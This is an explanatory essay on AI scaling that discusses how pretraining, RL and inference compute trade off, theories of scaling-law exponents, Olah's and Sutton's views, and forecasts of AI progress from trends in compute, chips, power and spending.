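Even if we were certain that progress sped up in 2024, we could not tell how much was due to more RL, more inference compute or written-out reasoning, because all three arrived within a few months of each other. The timing at individual companies helps a little. As nostalgebraist observes, if the pace had doubled twice across the industry, the frontier should have ended up moving four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, OpenAI sped up once, in 2024, and Anthropic once, in late 2025, which fits a method that each company adopted in turn better than a general acceleration. The argument would be stronger with an independent date for Anthropic's move to large-scale RL. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, gained 7.6 points over its predecessor at the same loss, so the later stages of training were already improving Anthropic's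 models well before the company's trend steepened.

### How short the list is now

Ord's remarks on how a company should divide its compute suggest a way to reconcile the two answers. Suppose that ability is

a × ln P + b × ln R + c × ln I,

where P, R and I are the compute spent on pretraining, RL and inference. An extra unit of compute then adds a/P, b/R or c/I, depending on where it goes. The best split makes these equal, so the three amounts should stand in the ratio a : b : c. Ord suggests 3 : 1 : 2 as an example, with pretraining's share likely to fall as good text runs out.

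With those weights, doubling RL compute brings a third of the gain that doubling pretraining compute does. But when RL uses only 3.75 percent as much compute as pretraining, as it did for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, each additional operation adds about nine times as much ability in RL as in pretraining. A company in that position should put more compute into RL, and progress will be unusually fast while it does. The advantage disappears once RL compute reaches a third of pretraining compute. After that, all three amounts grow in proportion to the total budget, doubling the budget always adds the same amount of ability, and a single figure for compute is enough again.

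Under this model, RL and inference are new ways to use an old driver, and each brings a one-time burst of progress when it is first introduced. But the simple sum leaves out how much pretraining, RL and inference depend on one another. A stronger base model raises what RL can achieve, and RL determines how much a model gains from thinking longer, so a company that neglected one would get less from the others than the formula implies.

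It also assumes working training methods and a steady supply of graded tasks, neither of which compute alone provides. Researchers had to find methods that made RL on language models work, which counts as algorithmic progress. Developers must also keep supplying graded tasks, which are a form of data. Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, or practice settings with tasks and a grader, according to 凤凰网. More chips help little where nobody can write a reliable grader. Ord suspects that benchmarks have become a worse guide to ability outside the fields that developers train on.

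The drivers are therefore still compute, methods and data, but the size of a single training run is no longer a convenient measure of compute. GPT-5 was a better model than GPT-4.5, though it very likely took less training compute. Kaplan thinks that a company could stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and RL.

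## Whether the pattern makes the field dull or elegant

In the 2021 80,000 Hours interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah answered a listener who had asked how much of the progress in AI came from new algorithms and how much from running similar ones with more data and compute. Olah studies the inner workings of neural networks and had just helped to found Anthropic. He took the question to imply a complaint that the subject would be rather boring if more compute explained all the progress, and he disagreed with that complaint.

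Estimates of how much progress at the frontier comes from compute range from about half to all of it, so people who call the field dull because compute drives its progress are at least partly right about the cause. But to conclude that the field is dull, they also have to believe that scale makes clever methods pointless and that a field which advances by spending more has little left to discover.

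### The bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) makes the best-known argument that scale overtakes cleverness. Researchers usually plan a project as if their compute were fixed, in which case the best way to improve a program is to build in what people know about the task. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and before long someone can run a more general method at a scale where the built-in knowledge no longer helps, or even gets in the way.

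In chess, the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on a massive search through possible moves. Researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game were dismayed, and objected that people didn't play that way. Go followed the same course 20 years later. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Computer vision researchers later dropped hand-designed ways of finding edges and shapes in favour of neural networks. Sutton thinks search and learning are the two methods that can keep using more compute without limit.

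These examples all come from fields where a general method eventually won, and Sutton doesn't count the general methods that used a lot of compute and failed. His essay also supports the charge of dullness less than people often suppose, because it ranks ideas by how much they benefit from more compute, and researchers still have to find the ones that benefit most. The transformer was one, since its advantage over the LSTM seems to grow with scale.

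The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied about a week later, in *A Better Lesson*, that human ingenuity had moved to other parts of the work. People designed the structure of convolutional networks, then the great success of deep learning in vision, so that an object counts as the same object wherever it appears in the picture. Making a network learn this from examples would raise the cost of training by many orders of magnitude. People also choose the architecture and the training procedure, and they put knowledge into the data when they label it. Brooks mentions a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. No human driver would do this, because people know that stop signs are red. Brooks argues that collecting enough labelled images to correct the mistake would build in human knowledge just as surely as programming a sense of colour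 would.

Brooks was right about where the work went. According to *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems*, an industry of data providers now pays people to do difficult tasks and record their thinking, because ordinary text contains so few examples of new theorems or whole codebases. His warnings about cost have held up less well. He thought that depending on training runs only very large companies could afford was unsustainable, and he pointed out that progress in chips was slowing. But frontier training compute kept growing about fivefold a year, largely because companies bought many more chips.

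The two essays conflict less than their titles suggest, because a designer can work hard on a model while assuming very little about the task. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* argues that the bitter lesson is about such assumptions. A built-in assumption helps a model that is too small to learn everything in its data. But no assumption made by hand fits real data exactly, so with enough data and compute it starts to limit the model. Convolution is an exception for images and sounds. Engineers still use it there because its assumption closely matches how such data arises, but they mostly don't use it for language, where no similar assumption holds.

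### What more spending leaves to discover

*Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* suggests that researchers were slow to discover scaling because several other things had to work first. If scaling only meant making models bigger, they could have discovered it early, since anyone can try a slightly bigger model. The paper compares a model to a telescope, where more parameters are like a wider aperture and longer training is like a longer exposure. Both reveal finer detail, unless the instrument is too noisy or there is no finer detail in the sky to see.

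The training objective has to keep rewarding a more accurate representation of the data. A network that sorts photographs into cats and dogs can reach a perfect score by detecting a few differences, and making it larger then brings no improvement. Predicting the next token has no such shortcut. The data must also contain patterns at every level of difficulty, so that there is always something slightly harder to learn. Finally, the method that adjusts the parameters must stay stable in large networks, and simple versions did not. On this account, large-scale training became possible only with Adam, an optimizer that sets the size of the adjustment separately for each parameter. Much of this is a practitioner's intuition rather than measurement, but it fits the evidence that new training recipes have mattered most for very large runs.

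Working out which text will teach a model the wanted skills at a practical scale is also a research problem. A good model often has a lower loss on a mathematics textbook than on a stranger's blog, even though people find mathematics harder than gossip, because the textbook's logic makes it easier to predict, while the blogger may change the subject at any moment. A model trained on a random sample of the web therefore uses much of its capacity on forum styles and celebrity news before it learns any advanced mathematics. Scaling up such a model would still improve its mathematics, but extremely slowly.

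So there is plenty left to discover, and the last premise of the complaint is false as it stands. Whether the discoveries are enjoyable is a matter of taste. Many of them concern numerical stability, data pipelines and training settings, which may not appeal to someone who entered the field hoping to find out how thinking works.

### The comparison with physics

The same curves can also look elegant, because they relate the performance of a network with billions of parameters to a few numbers. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) emphasises that, within a family of architectures, the final loss depends predictably on just three: compute, the amount of data and the size of the network. Olah reports that people often compare this to statistical physics, where a few quantities such as temperature, pressure and volume describe most of what a gas does, though nobody can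 follow every particle. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, also cite studies that found the same power-law form for image classifiers as for language models, sometimes over many orders of magnitude.

But the constants differ between tasks. The exponent for model size was about 0.076 in language and about 0.5 in image classification, so doubling the parameters lowers the loss by 5 percent in the first and 29 percent in the second. The ideal gas law, by contrast, has the same constant for every gas. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats a scaling law as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem, because the slope can change from one range to another. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) adds that centuries of precise experiments support physical laws,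 and that even the power-law form of scaling laws may be an artefact of fitting too few alternatives.

Log-log plots make this problem worse because many curves look straight on them. Suppose a loss of 3.0 falls by 0.3 with every tenfold increase in compute. This isn't a power law, but if the loss is measured at four points, each with ten times the compute of the last, a power law drawn through the first and last points comes within 2% of the other two.

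| Compute | True loss | Power-law fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 2.70 | 2.66 |
| 100 | 2.40 | 2.37 |
| 1,000 | 2.10 | 2.10 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.30 | 1.03 |

The two curves never differ by more than 2 percent within the measured range, but when they are extended to a billion times the compute, one gives a loss more than three times the other. A straight line is even easier to get when the fit includes a floor, because the analyst subtracts the floor before plotting and can choose the value that best lines up the points.

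This is a good reason to distrust a power law fitted over a short range, but the best-known scaling laws have stronger support. Kaplan and colleagues measured the trend with compute over eight orders of magnitude, where a curve like the one in the table would bend visibly. OpenAI also accurately forecast GPT-4's loss in advance, and a curve that merely fit old data would probably have missed. A law can also hold only within a limited range and still be a law. The ideal gas law fails badly when a gas condenses into a liquid, but physicists still value it because they know why it works and when it will stop working.

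Like scaling laws, the gas laws began as fits to measurements, and physicists later derived them from the motion of molecules. A comparable explanation of scaling laws would predict the exponents from something researchers can measure separately. Researchers have proposed several theories to do this for α, the exponent for parameters, or β, the exponent for data.

### The dimension of the data

Sharma and Kaplan's explanation is geometric. If a statue is photographed under a lamp that can move left or right and up or down, each photograph may have a million pixels, but the photographs vary in only two independent ways. They therefore lie on a two-dimensional surface within the space of all possible images. The intrinsic dimension of data, d, is the number of independent ways in which the data vary.

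Now suppose a model approximates a smooth function on this surface by dividing it into cells of width s and fitting a flat piece in each. Covering the surface takes about N = s^(−d) cells, and the theory assumes roughly one parameter per cell. The error inside a cell is proportional to s², and the loss is proportional to the square of the error, s⁴. Substituting s = N^(−1/d) gives

L ∝ N^(−4/d), so α ≈ 4/d.

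Halving the width of the cells takes 2^d times as many parameters. Data that vary in many ways (large d) therefore have a small exponent, and the loss can keep falling over many orders of magnitude of model size before the model runs out of detail to resolve. The theory also implies that architecture should have little effect on the exponent unless it changes d.

Sharma and Kaplan tested this on small networks that learned to imitate the outputs of other networks, so they could choose how many inputs mattered. They estimated d from the distances between neighbouring points in the trained network's internal activity, and 4/α matched this estimate closely. It also matched well for a simple image classifier. For language, an α of 0.076 implies a dimension of about 53, but the measured dimension in a small GPT-2 model was at least 90.

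The results are still consistent with a weaker form of the theory, in which α is at least 4/d, because data with a simple hidden structure can be easier to learn than their dimension suggests. But a dimension of 90 only implies an exponent of at least 0.044, which is far from predicting 0.076. Measurements of such high dimensions are also unreliable and usually too low. Within a single passage of 1,024 tokens, the measured dimension was only about 7, so the dimension of text may not have a single value.

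*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) developed the idea further and found that merging an image dataset's categories into broader ones did not change the exponent for data. This supports the view that the exponent reflects the images more than the task.

### Skills learned in order of frequency

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) assumes that a model learns separate pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta. The model either has a quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently used quanta first. Suppose the k-th most common quantum matters for a share of tokens proportional to k^(−(α+1)). Once a model has learned the first n quanta, its remaining reducible loss comes from the rarer ones, whose combined share is proportional to n^(−α). If each quantum takes the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to the parameter count N,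 and the loss falls as N^(−α).

The theory also gives an exponent for data. If a model has to see a skill used some minimum number of times before learning it, the rarest skill it can learn from D tokens has a rank proportional to D^(1/(α+1)). It follows that

β = α/(α + 1).

To check that the mechanism can work, Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 puzzles, some much more common than others. In each puzzle, the network received a string of 100 ones and zeros and had to determine whether the number of ones in three particular places was odd or even. The network abruptly learned to solve each puzzle, roughly in order from most to least common, while the average loss fell smoothly along a power law. This supports the idea that a smooth loss curve can be the sum of many sudden gains in ability.

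The evidence from language is weaker. In the Pythia family of open models, the loss on some tokens dropped suddenly at a certain model size, as the theory predicts. On most tokens, the loss improved at several sizes, so if the theory is right, each of those predictions draws on many skills. Michaud and colleagues also developed a way to automatically sort a model's predictions by skill, and tentatively found that the frequencies of these skills roughly followed the power law the theory requires.

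One can also test the formula for β against published exponents.

| Source of the exponents | α | β by the formula | β as fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.095 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.26 | 0.366 |

The formula always makes β smaller than α, but β is larger in two of these fits, and Sharma and Kaplan remark that it is larger in almost all the studies they know. The central idea about skills could still be right, because the formula for β also assumes that every skill takes the same number of examples to learn. But the simplest version of the theory does badly on the only relation it predicts that doesn't require measuring skills.

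### Overlapping features

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, question the assumption that a model simply lacks what it hasn't learned. A network represents each token or concept as a direction in a space with as many dimensions as the network's width. A three-dimensional space has room for only three directions at right angles to one another. A language model has a few thousand dimensions and a vocabulary of over 50,000 tokens, so many directions have to overlap, which researchers call superposition. Activating one feature therefore slightly activates others, and this interference adds to the loss.

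Liu and colleagues studied a toy network that compressed up to 10,240 features into far fewer dimensions and then reconstructed them. They used a training setting to control the degree of superposition. With little superposition, the network represented only the most common features, much as in the theory of Michaud and colleagues, and the loss followed a power law only if the frequencies of the features did. With strong superposition, the network represented every feature imperfectly, and the loss fell in inverse proportion to the number of dimensions. This held even if the feature frequencies didn't follow a power law, as long as they weren't too unequal.

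The change occurs because, when many directions spread out as evenly as they can in a space of m dimensions, the squared overlap between two of them is typically about 1/m. Doubling the width therefore halves the interference, regardless of which features are common.

In four families of open language models, with 100 million to 70 billion parameters, the average squared overlap shrank roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width. The part of the loss that depends on size fell with an exponent of 0.91, close to the predicted 1. The Chinchilla results imply a similar exponent. In those models the number of parameters, N, grows as m^2.52, so an α of 0.35 for parameters corresponds to 2.52 × 0.35, or 0.88, for width.

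This is the best numerical agreement of any of these theories for language models of a realistic size, but it concerns width and so doesn't give a value for α. Calculating α also requires knowing how the loss depends on depth (the number of layers), which Liu and colleagues' toy network leaves out. They suspect depth matters more above 70 billion parameters, where developers have mostly added layers instead of width. They also didn't study how loss depends on data.

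The agreement depends on fitting the data with a formula that includes a floor on the loss. Kaplan and colleagues' formula has no floor, and its α of 0.076 would give an exponent for width of only about 0.19. The choice of formula also affects Sharma and Kaplan's theory. There, an α of 0.35 would imply a dimension of about 11, even further from the measured 90 than the dimension implied by 0.076. Theorists have therefore been trying to explain two quite different numbers for supposedly the same property of language models, and no single theory can match both.

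### How far back a model can look

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts β from measurements of the text. It proposes that more data lets a model use words further back. The correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, roughly as n^(−b). A dataset of D tokens also contains chance correlations, whose strength shrinks as D^(−1/2). The model can learn from a token n places back only if the real correlation is stronger than the chance ones, so the furthest useful distance grows as D^(1/(2b)).

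Looking further back makes the next token easier to predict. The remaining uncertainty, above the floor that no model can get below, falls with distance as n^(−g). Putting in the furthest useful distance gives a loss that falls as D^(−g/(2b)), so

β = g/(2b).

The formula has no free parameters to fit to the loss curve. Cagnetta and colleagues measured g and b in two collections of text and then trained models on samples of different sizes.

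| Text | g | b | Predicted β |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (simple stories written by AI) | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

The exponents of the measured loss curves agreed with these predictions within the margins of error over most of the range. For TinyStories, doubling the text extends the useful distance by about 48 percent and removes about 12 percent of the reducible loss. Cagnetta and colleagues also plotted a separate loss curve for each amount of preceding text. When they rescaled the axes using only g and b, the curves overlapped, as the theory predicted.

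They had to estimate g with trained language models, because counting every possible sequence of words is impractical. This could make the argument circular, since the theory is supposed to explain how such models behave. But several kinds of model gave consistent values, including some that aren't transformers, so g is probably a property of the text. Scale is the greater limitation. The useful distance in these experiments was a few tens of tokens, while leading models train on trillions of tokens and can take in more than 100,000 at once. In Wikipedia articles, the connection between tokens already follows a different slope beyond about 32 tokens.

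### Whether the exponents are universal

Most of these theories trace the power law to a power law in the data. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) describes a newer view in which the exponents come from general features of the network and hardly depend on the data. Superposition is one mechanism of this kind, and *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) proposes another to explain the exponent for data. Language models use softmax to turn raw scores into probabilities. A model has to push the scores ever further apart to give one option nearly all the probability. In this theory, the scores grow and the loss falls with exponents of about one third. The paper reports values close to that in some parts of real language models.

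*Neural Scaling Universality* also proposes that the exponents are fixed for all models of the current general type, and that better designs and data change only the multiplying constants. This would be the closest thing the field has to a physical law. It would also be bad news for anyone hoping to make the curve steeper, because better designs and data could only lower the whole curve. But if Cagnetta and colleagues are right, the slope depends on the text, and a developer might improve it by choosing different text.

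The evidence so far is mixed. Besiroglu and colleagues' β of 0.366 is close to one third, while the two values that Cagnetta and colleagues found are about half that and differ from each other, as expected if the data matter. But the gap between those two is only slightly larger than their combined margins of error, and both come from small models. Gundlach and colleagues found a steeper curve for transformers than for LSTMs, which shows that architecture can affect the slope, though an LSTM has no attention mechanism and might belong to another class. Training the same large model on several texts with very different values of g and b would do much to settle the question.

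None of this covers the later stages of training. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), which studied programs that learn board games, reports no known complete theory of scaling in any kind of RL. The kind of elegance physicists look for is therefore still partly a hope. The regularity is real, and parts of it have promising explanations, but nobody can yet derive the scaling law of a leading language model from first principles.

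### Olah's comparison with biology

Olah finds the subject beautiful even without such a derivation. He told 80,000 Hours that calling AI boring because a few inputs drive it is like calling the universe boring because it follows simple physical laws, or evolution boring because it only selects for survival. In *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), he calls this "a kind of biological beauty". Training is a simple rule, like the natural selection that produced eyes and immune systems, and in Olah's view its interesting results are the structures that form inside the network.

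A loss curve doesn't show these structures, some of which are surprisingly specific. In CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions, one artificial neuron responds to the colour yellow and to the words "yellow", "lemon" and "banana". Another responds to drawings and photographs of Spider-Man and to his written name, much like cells in the human brain that respond to both a famous person's picture and name. Networks that differ in design and training data often develop the same features. *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021), a note by Olah, compares this with the separate evolution of echolocation in bats and dolphins. Larger vision networks sometimes have several specialised detectors where smaller ones have one.

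The biological view also turns the comparison with gases into a reason to study a network's parts. Someone who knows a gas's temperature and pressure still needs a theory of molecules to predict when it will condense. Olah thinks that studying a network's parts could likewise explain where scaling laws break down. His example is the induction head, a small mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever token came after it. When induction heads form during training, they can cause a visible bump in the loss curve. Olah believes they also explain a bump in one of Kaplan and colleagues' original graphs, at the point where the best network changes from one layer to two.

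Olah speculates that scaling laws might come from many such mechanisms, each lowering the loss a little and some depending on others. This resembles the theory of Michaud and colleagues, except that researchers would identify the skills by studying the network's internals. They are a long way from doing so. In 2021, the largest mechanism anyone had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions. Two years later, Olah wrote that superposition had made such structure much harder to find in language models than in vision models.

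Sutton would probably doubt that the effort can succeed. *The Bitter Lesson* describes the contents of minds as endlessly complex and advises researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about them. But Sutton mainly criticizes researchers who build their own ideas into a program, whereas Olah wants to find out what a program has learned by itself. Whether what a program learns is simple enough to understand is an empirical question, and the fact that different networks learn some of the same features is some reason for hope.

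Olah's answer counters the claim that a simple overall pattern leaves nothing to study. It is less helpful to researchers who complain that their ideas no longer improve performance, because their work would become more about examining how models are structured than inventing ways to improve them.

### Who can still do the research

Many academics care more about the practical effect of scaling than about its beauty. Brooks warned in 2019 that training was becoming too expensive for individuals and even large university departments. Olah agreed in 2021 that the change was painful. Machine learning had been like mathematics, where a doctoral student needs little besides time to think, but it was becoming more like particle physics or space astronomy. No single university group could build the Hubble telescope or CERN's particle accelerators, so those fields developed ways to share the cost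 of large experiments. Olah suggested that a few organisations might train large models while many people studied them, and that careful work on small models could still teach researchers about large ones. He admitted a selfish interest in the first suggestion, because he studies finished models himself.

The comparison with CERN has an important limit, because CERN is a public institution that shares its results, while private companies train the leading AI models and keep most of the details secret. Even the loss curves from OpenAI and Anthropic omit the compute behind each point.

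In her 2025 essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that faith in scaling had shut universities out and led companies to stop publishing, even though the relationship between training compute and performance was uncertain and changing quickly. In November of that year, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was returning to an age of research, now with big computers. His reasons included that text for pretraining is limited and that models still generalise much worse than people do. Brooks made a related point, that a person can learn from a handful of examples.

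The events of 2026 support parts of both arguments. Hooker was right that the size of a training run had become a poor guide to a model's quality, as Anthropic's progress that year, mostly with runs below 10^26 FLOP, shows. The sharp fall in OpenAI's loss may have come partly from accumulated research, as gw suggests and Sutskever might have expected. But larger runs may have contributed too, and the fall is evidence against the idea that pretraining could yield little further improvement. Research and scaling seem to have advanced together. The year's results don't settle Sutskever's deeper claim that current methods lack something people use when they generalise.

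A return to research doesn't necessarily bring the work back to universities, because developers need huge amounts of compute for experiments as well as for final training runs. Theory is more accessible to academics. Sharma and Kaplan worked in a physics department, and Liu and colleagues got useful results from toy networks and from models that others had released. But Cagnetta and colleagues could test their formula only on small models, and they hope their results will encourage tests with the much larger datasets and longer texts available in industry.

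## Forecasting AI from trends in its inputs

Forecasters can use a leading model's scaling law as long as it keeps holding, even though nobody can yet derive it from first principles. If a few inputs drive most of the progress and grow at steady rates, forecasters can project them several years ahead and estimate what the resulting models will do. Inputs are also easier to predict than abilities, because companies order chips and apply for power connections years before using them, while no developer can say in advance which open problem its next model will solve.

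### From spending to a date

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (September 2025), commissioned by Google DeepMind, is the most complete example of the method. It first extrapolates training costs and power use. The cost of training a leading model had risen about 2.5-fold a year, and the power drawn by the largest runs had risen 2.1-fold a year, to over 100 megawatts. If such trends continue, the largest training cluster of 2030 will cost about $200 billion, and the largest run will draw about 10 gigawatts, more than all but the biggest power stations produce. This step assumes that investors will continue to expect a return.

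The next step is to convert spending into training compute, which should grow at the rate of spending growth multiplied by the growth in compute per dollar. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* put annual growth at 3.5-fold for training costs and 1.49-fold for chip performance per dollar. Multiplying the two gives 5.2-fold annual growth in training compute, close to the fivefold growth that Epoch AI measures directly. If companies put the extra money into larger runs, the largest run of 2030 will use about 10^29 FLOP, around 1,000 times as much as the largest of 2025. The biggest cluster of 2020 would have needed more than 3,000 years to perform that many operations.

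Many forecasters then multiply the yearly growth in compute by the yearly growth in efficiency. In Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt expected compute to grow 3.5-fold a year and guessed that efficiency was growing 4.5-fold, so effective compute would grow 16-fold. This assumes that efficiency would improve just as fast if compute grew more slowly. *AI in 2030* is more cautious and treats new methods mainly as a way to make larger training runs worthwhile.

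Epoch AI forecasts abilities from compute by extending trends in benchmark scores. It assumes that once models start to improve at a task, further scaling will improve them fairly predictably. The link between compute and scores is loose across different developers' models. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, differences in training compute account for only 45 percent of the variance in scores. There is also no trend to extend for tasks on which models have made no progress. The report's example, in 2025, was proving a substantial new theorem without help.

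The last step is to predict when AI will be able to do a given kind of work, which assumes that a model with a high benchmark score can do the corresponding work. Epoch AI declined to predict when AI will be able to do any intellectual task as well as a skilled person, because nobody knows how much compute that takes or whether current benchmarks cover the hardest parts of human work.

Ajeya Cotra tried to derive the missing number from biology in a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. If a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, a person has performed about 10^24 by the age of 30. Cotra estimated that all the nervous systems in evolutionary history performed about 10^41. She weighed these "anchors" and several in between against projections of spending, chip prices and efficiency, and got a median date of about 2050 for AI that transforms the economy. Two years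 later she moved it to about 2040. GPT-4 used 20 times the compute of the lowest anchor without transforming the economy, so that anchor was too low. But the choice among the others matters less than it might seem, because effective compute growing 15-fold a year would cover the 17 orders of magnitude between the lowest and highest anchors in under 15 years.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularised a simpler version in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He estimated that compute and efficiency each added about half an order of magnitude a year, so effective compute grew about tenfold a year. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4, four years later, to a bright high-school student, and argued that a second jump of that size, by about 2027, might produce a model able to do an AI researcher's job. In *Toby Ord on graphs AI companies would prefer you didn't (fully)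 understand*, an interview recorded in May 2025, Ord objected that the argument extended the pretraining curve far beyond GPT-4, and that the curve already seemed to have bent with GPT-4.5. Ord was right that GPT-4.5 disappointed, but reinforcement learning and longer thinking kept abilities rising, so Aschenbrenner's forecast of continued progress held up better than his reason for it.

The trend in the largest runs also doesn't describe every leading company. Epoch AI's figure of roughly 10,000-fold growth since 2020, when GPT-3 used 3 × 10^23 FLOP, puts the largest run at about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Anthropic has stayed at the frontier mostly with runs less than a thirtieth of that size.

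### If an input slows down

If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, or about 51,000-fold in four years. If compute growth drops to twofold a year and efficiency still grows threefold, effective compute grows only sixfold a year.

But slower growth in compute would probably slow the measured gain in efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues found that the most important improvements in method bring larger gains at larger scales. Suppose, for example, that new methods double efficiency each year at a fixed scale, and that the benefit also rises as the fourth root of compute. The yearly gain is then 2 × 5^0.25, or 3.0, if compute grows fivefold each year, and 2 × 2^0.25, or 2.4, if it doubles.

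| Scenario | Compute per year | Efficiency per year | Effective compute per year | After four years | Years to reach 51,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both trends continue | 5 | 3 | 15 | 51,000 | 4.0 |
| Compute slows | 2 | 3 | 6 | 1,300 | 6.0 |
| Efficiency slows with it | 2 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 510 | 6.9 |

After four years, the slowest scenario has a hundredth of the effective compute of the fastest. If ability depends on the logarithm of effective compute, models in the slowest scenario reach the same level about three years later. The Epoch Capabilities Index has been rising by 14 points a year. Its growth would fall to about 9 points a year if compute grew more slowly, and to about 8 if efficiency also improved more slowly.

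Uncertainty about efficiency gains affects the forecast almost as much as a slowdown would. Published estimates range from 1.6-fold to tenfold a year. If compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the 51,000-fold increase would take 5.2 years at the lowest estimate and 2.8 years at the highest.

### Ord's scaling paradox

All these scenarios involve enormous growth in the inputs. In *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025), Ord asks why anyone should be impressed by a method that needs so much. The 2020 law for compute says that loss falls as C^(−0.05). To halve the loss, C^0.05 has to double, so compute has to grow by a factor of

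2^(1/0.05) = 2^20 ≈ 1,050,000.

If accuracy is defined as the reciprocal of loss, the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists usually give up on methods whose compute requirements grow far more slowly than that. Ord thinks better algorithms don't remove the problem, because a threefold gain in efficiency cuts the compute required to a third but doesn't change the exponent. That is true of gains that are the same at every scale, but a scale-dependent improvement such as the transformer does change the exponent.

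The millionfold figure also depends on counting all of the loss, including the irreducible part that no model could remove. Under the 2022 formula, that part is at least 1.69, so no increase in compute can halve a loss of 1.94. But a hundredfold increase halves the reducible part, and a millionfold increase cuts it to about an eighth. The irreducible part also accounts for most of the bend that makes the 2022 curve look even worse to Ord than the 2020 one.

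A more important reply is that people don't want low loss for its own sake. GPT-3 used about 70 times the compute of GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times the compute of GPT-3. By the 2020 law, each step lowered the loss by only 19 percent, yet users found each new model strikingly better. Ord thinks the relation between compute and felt ability has been quite good, though he adds that one would hope for a noticeable difference from 70 times the resources, as between a £1 bottle of wine and a £70 one. Financial returns may grow faster still. A model that can do 90 percent of a job still needs an employee to do the rest, so a small technical improvement that lets it do the whole job could be worth a great deal of money.

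On this account, the early advocates of scaling noticed that the inputs had room to grow. A company could afford a $100 million experiment that was unthinkable for a computer science department. The paradox therefore gives no reason to expect progress to stop while the inputs keep multiplying, but a forecast has to include an estimate of how long that can continue.

### Money, chips, power and data

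Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for compute between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Three more years of fourfold growth would take its annual bill from $40 billion to about $2.6 trillion, roughly a twelfth of current US GDP. Anthropic could spend that much only if AI were already doing a large share of the economy's work.

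Revenue has so far kept up. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd calculates that the leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. But Constantin (2026) reports in *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* that an expert panel convened by Stanford University found no sign of AI's benefits in macroeconomic data or companies' returns, and concluded that AI "is not yet paying its way". Both findings can be true, since customers may pay for AI well before it makes them more profitable. The risk for forecasters is that investors lose patience before it does.

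The supply of chips also limits growth. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, about half as fast as training compute, so the largest run must take a growing share of the world's chips. *AI in 2030* puts that share at about 2.5 percent in 2025 and concludes that it can rise. It can't rise at this pace for long, however. If the world's stock of computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, fourfold annual growth in training compute would bring the largest run's share to about a quarter in 2030, and fivefold growth would bring it to about 80 percent. Companies also want chips for experiments and for serving customers, and Epoch AI finds that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

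Construction plans suggest that the trend can continue for a while. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion data centre to have the computing power of 3.7 million H100 chips by January 2028. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, so at 40 percent of full speed, a two-month run there would use about 8 × 10^27 FLOP. That is a thirteenth of the forecast for 2030, and growth of 4.5-fold a year would close the gap in under two years. However, Greenblatt estimated in 2025 that AI chips already took up about 15 percent of the capacity of chip factories, so their production could double fewer than three times before the industry had to build new factories. He expected compute growth to slow by about 2029, and progress in AI to slow perhaps two or three years after that.

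Power supply seems more likely to complicate the trend than to stop it. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, and companies can split a training run among several sites, so no single place has to supply 10 gigawatts. Local opposition is a newer obstacle. Constantin reports that US voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026.

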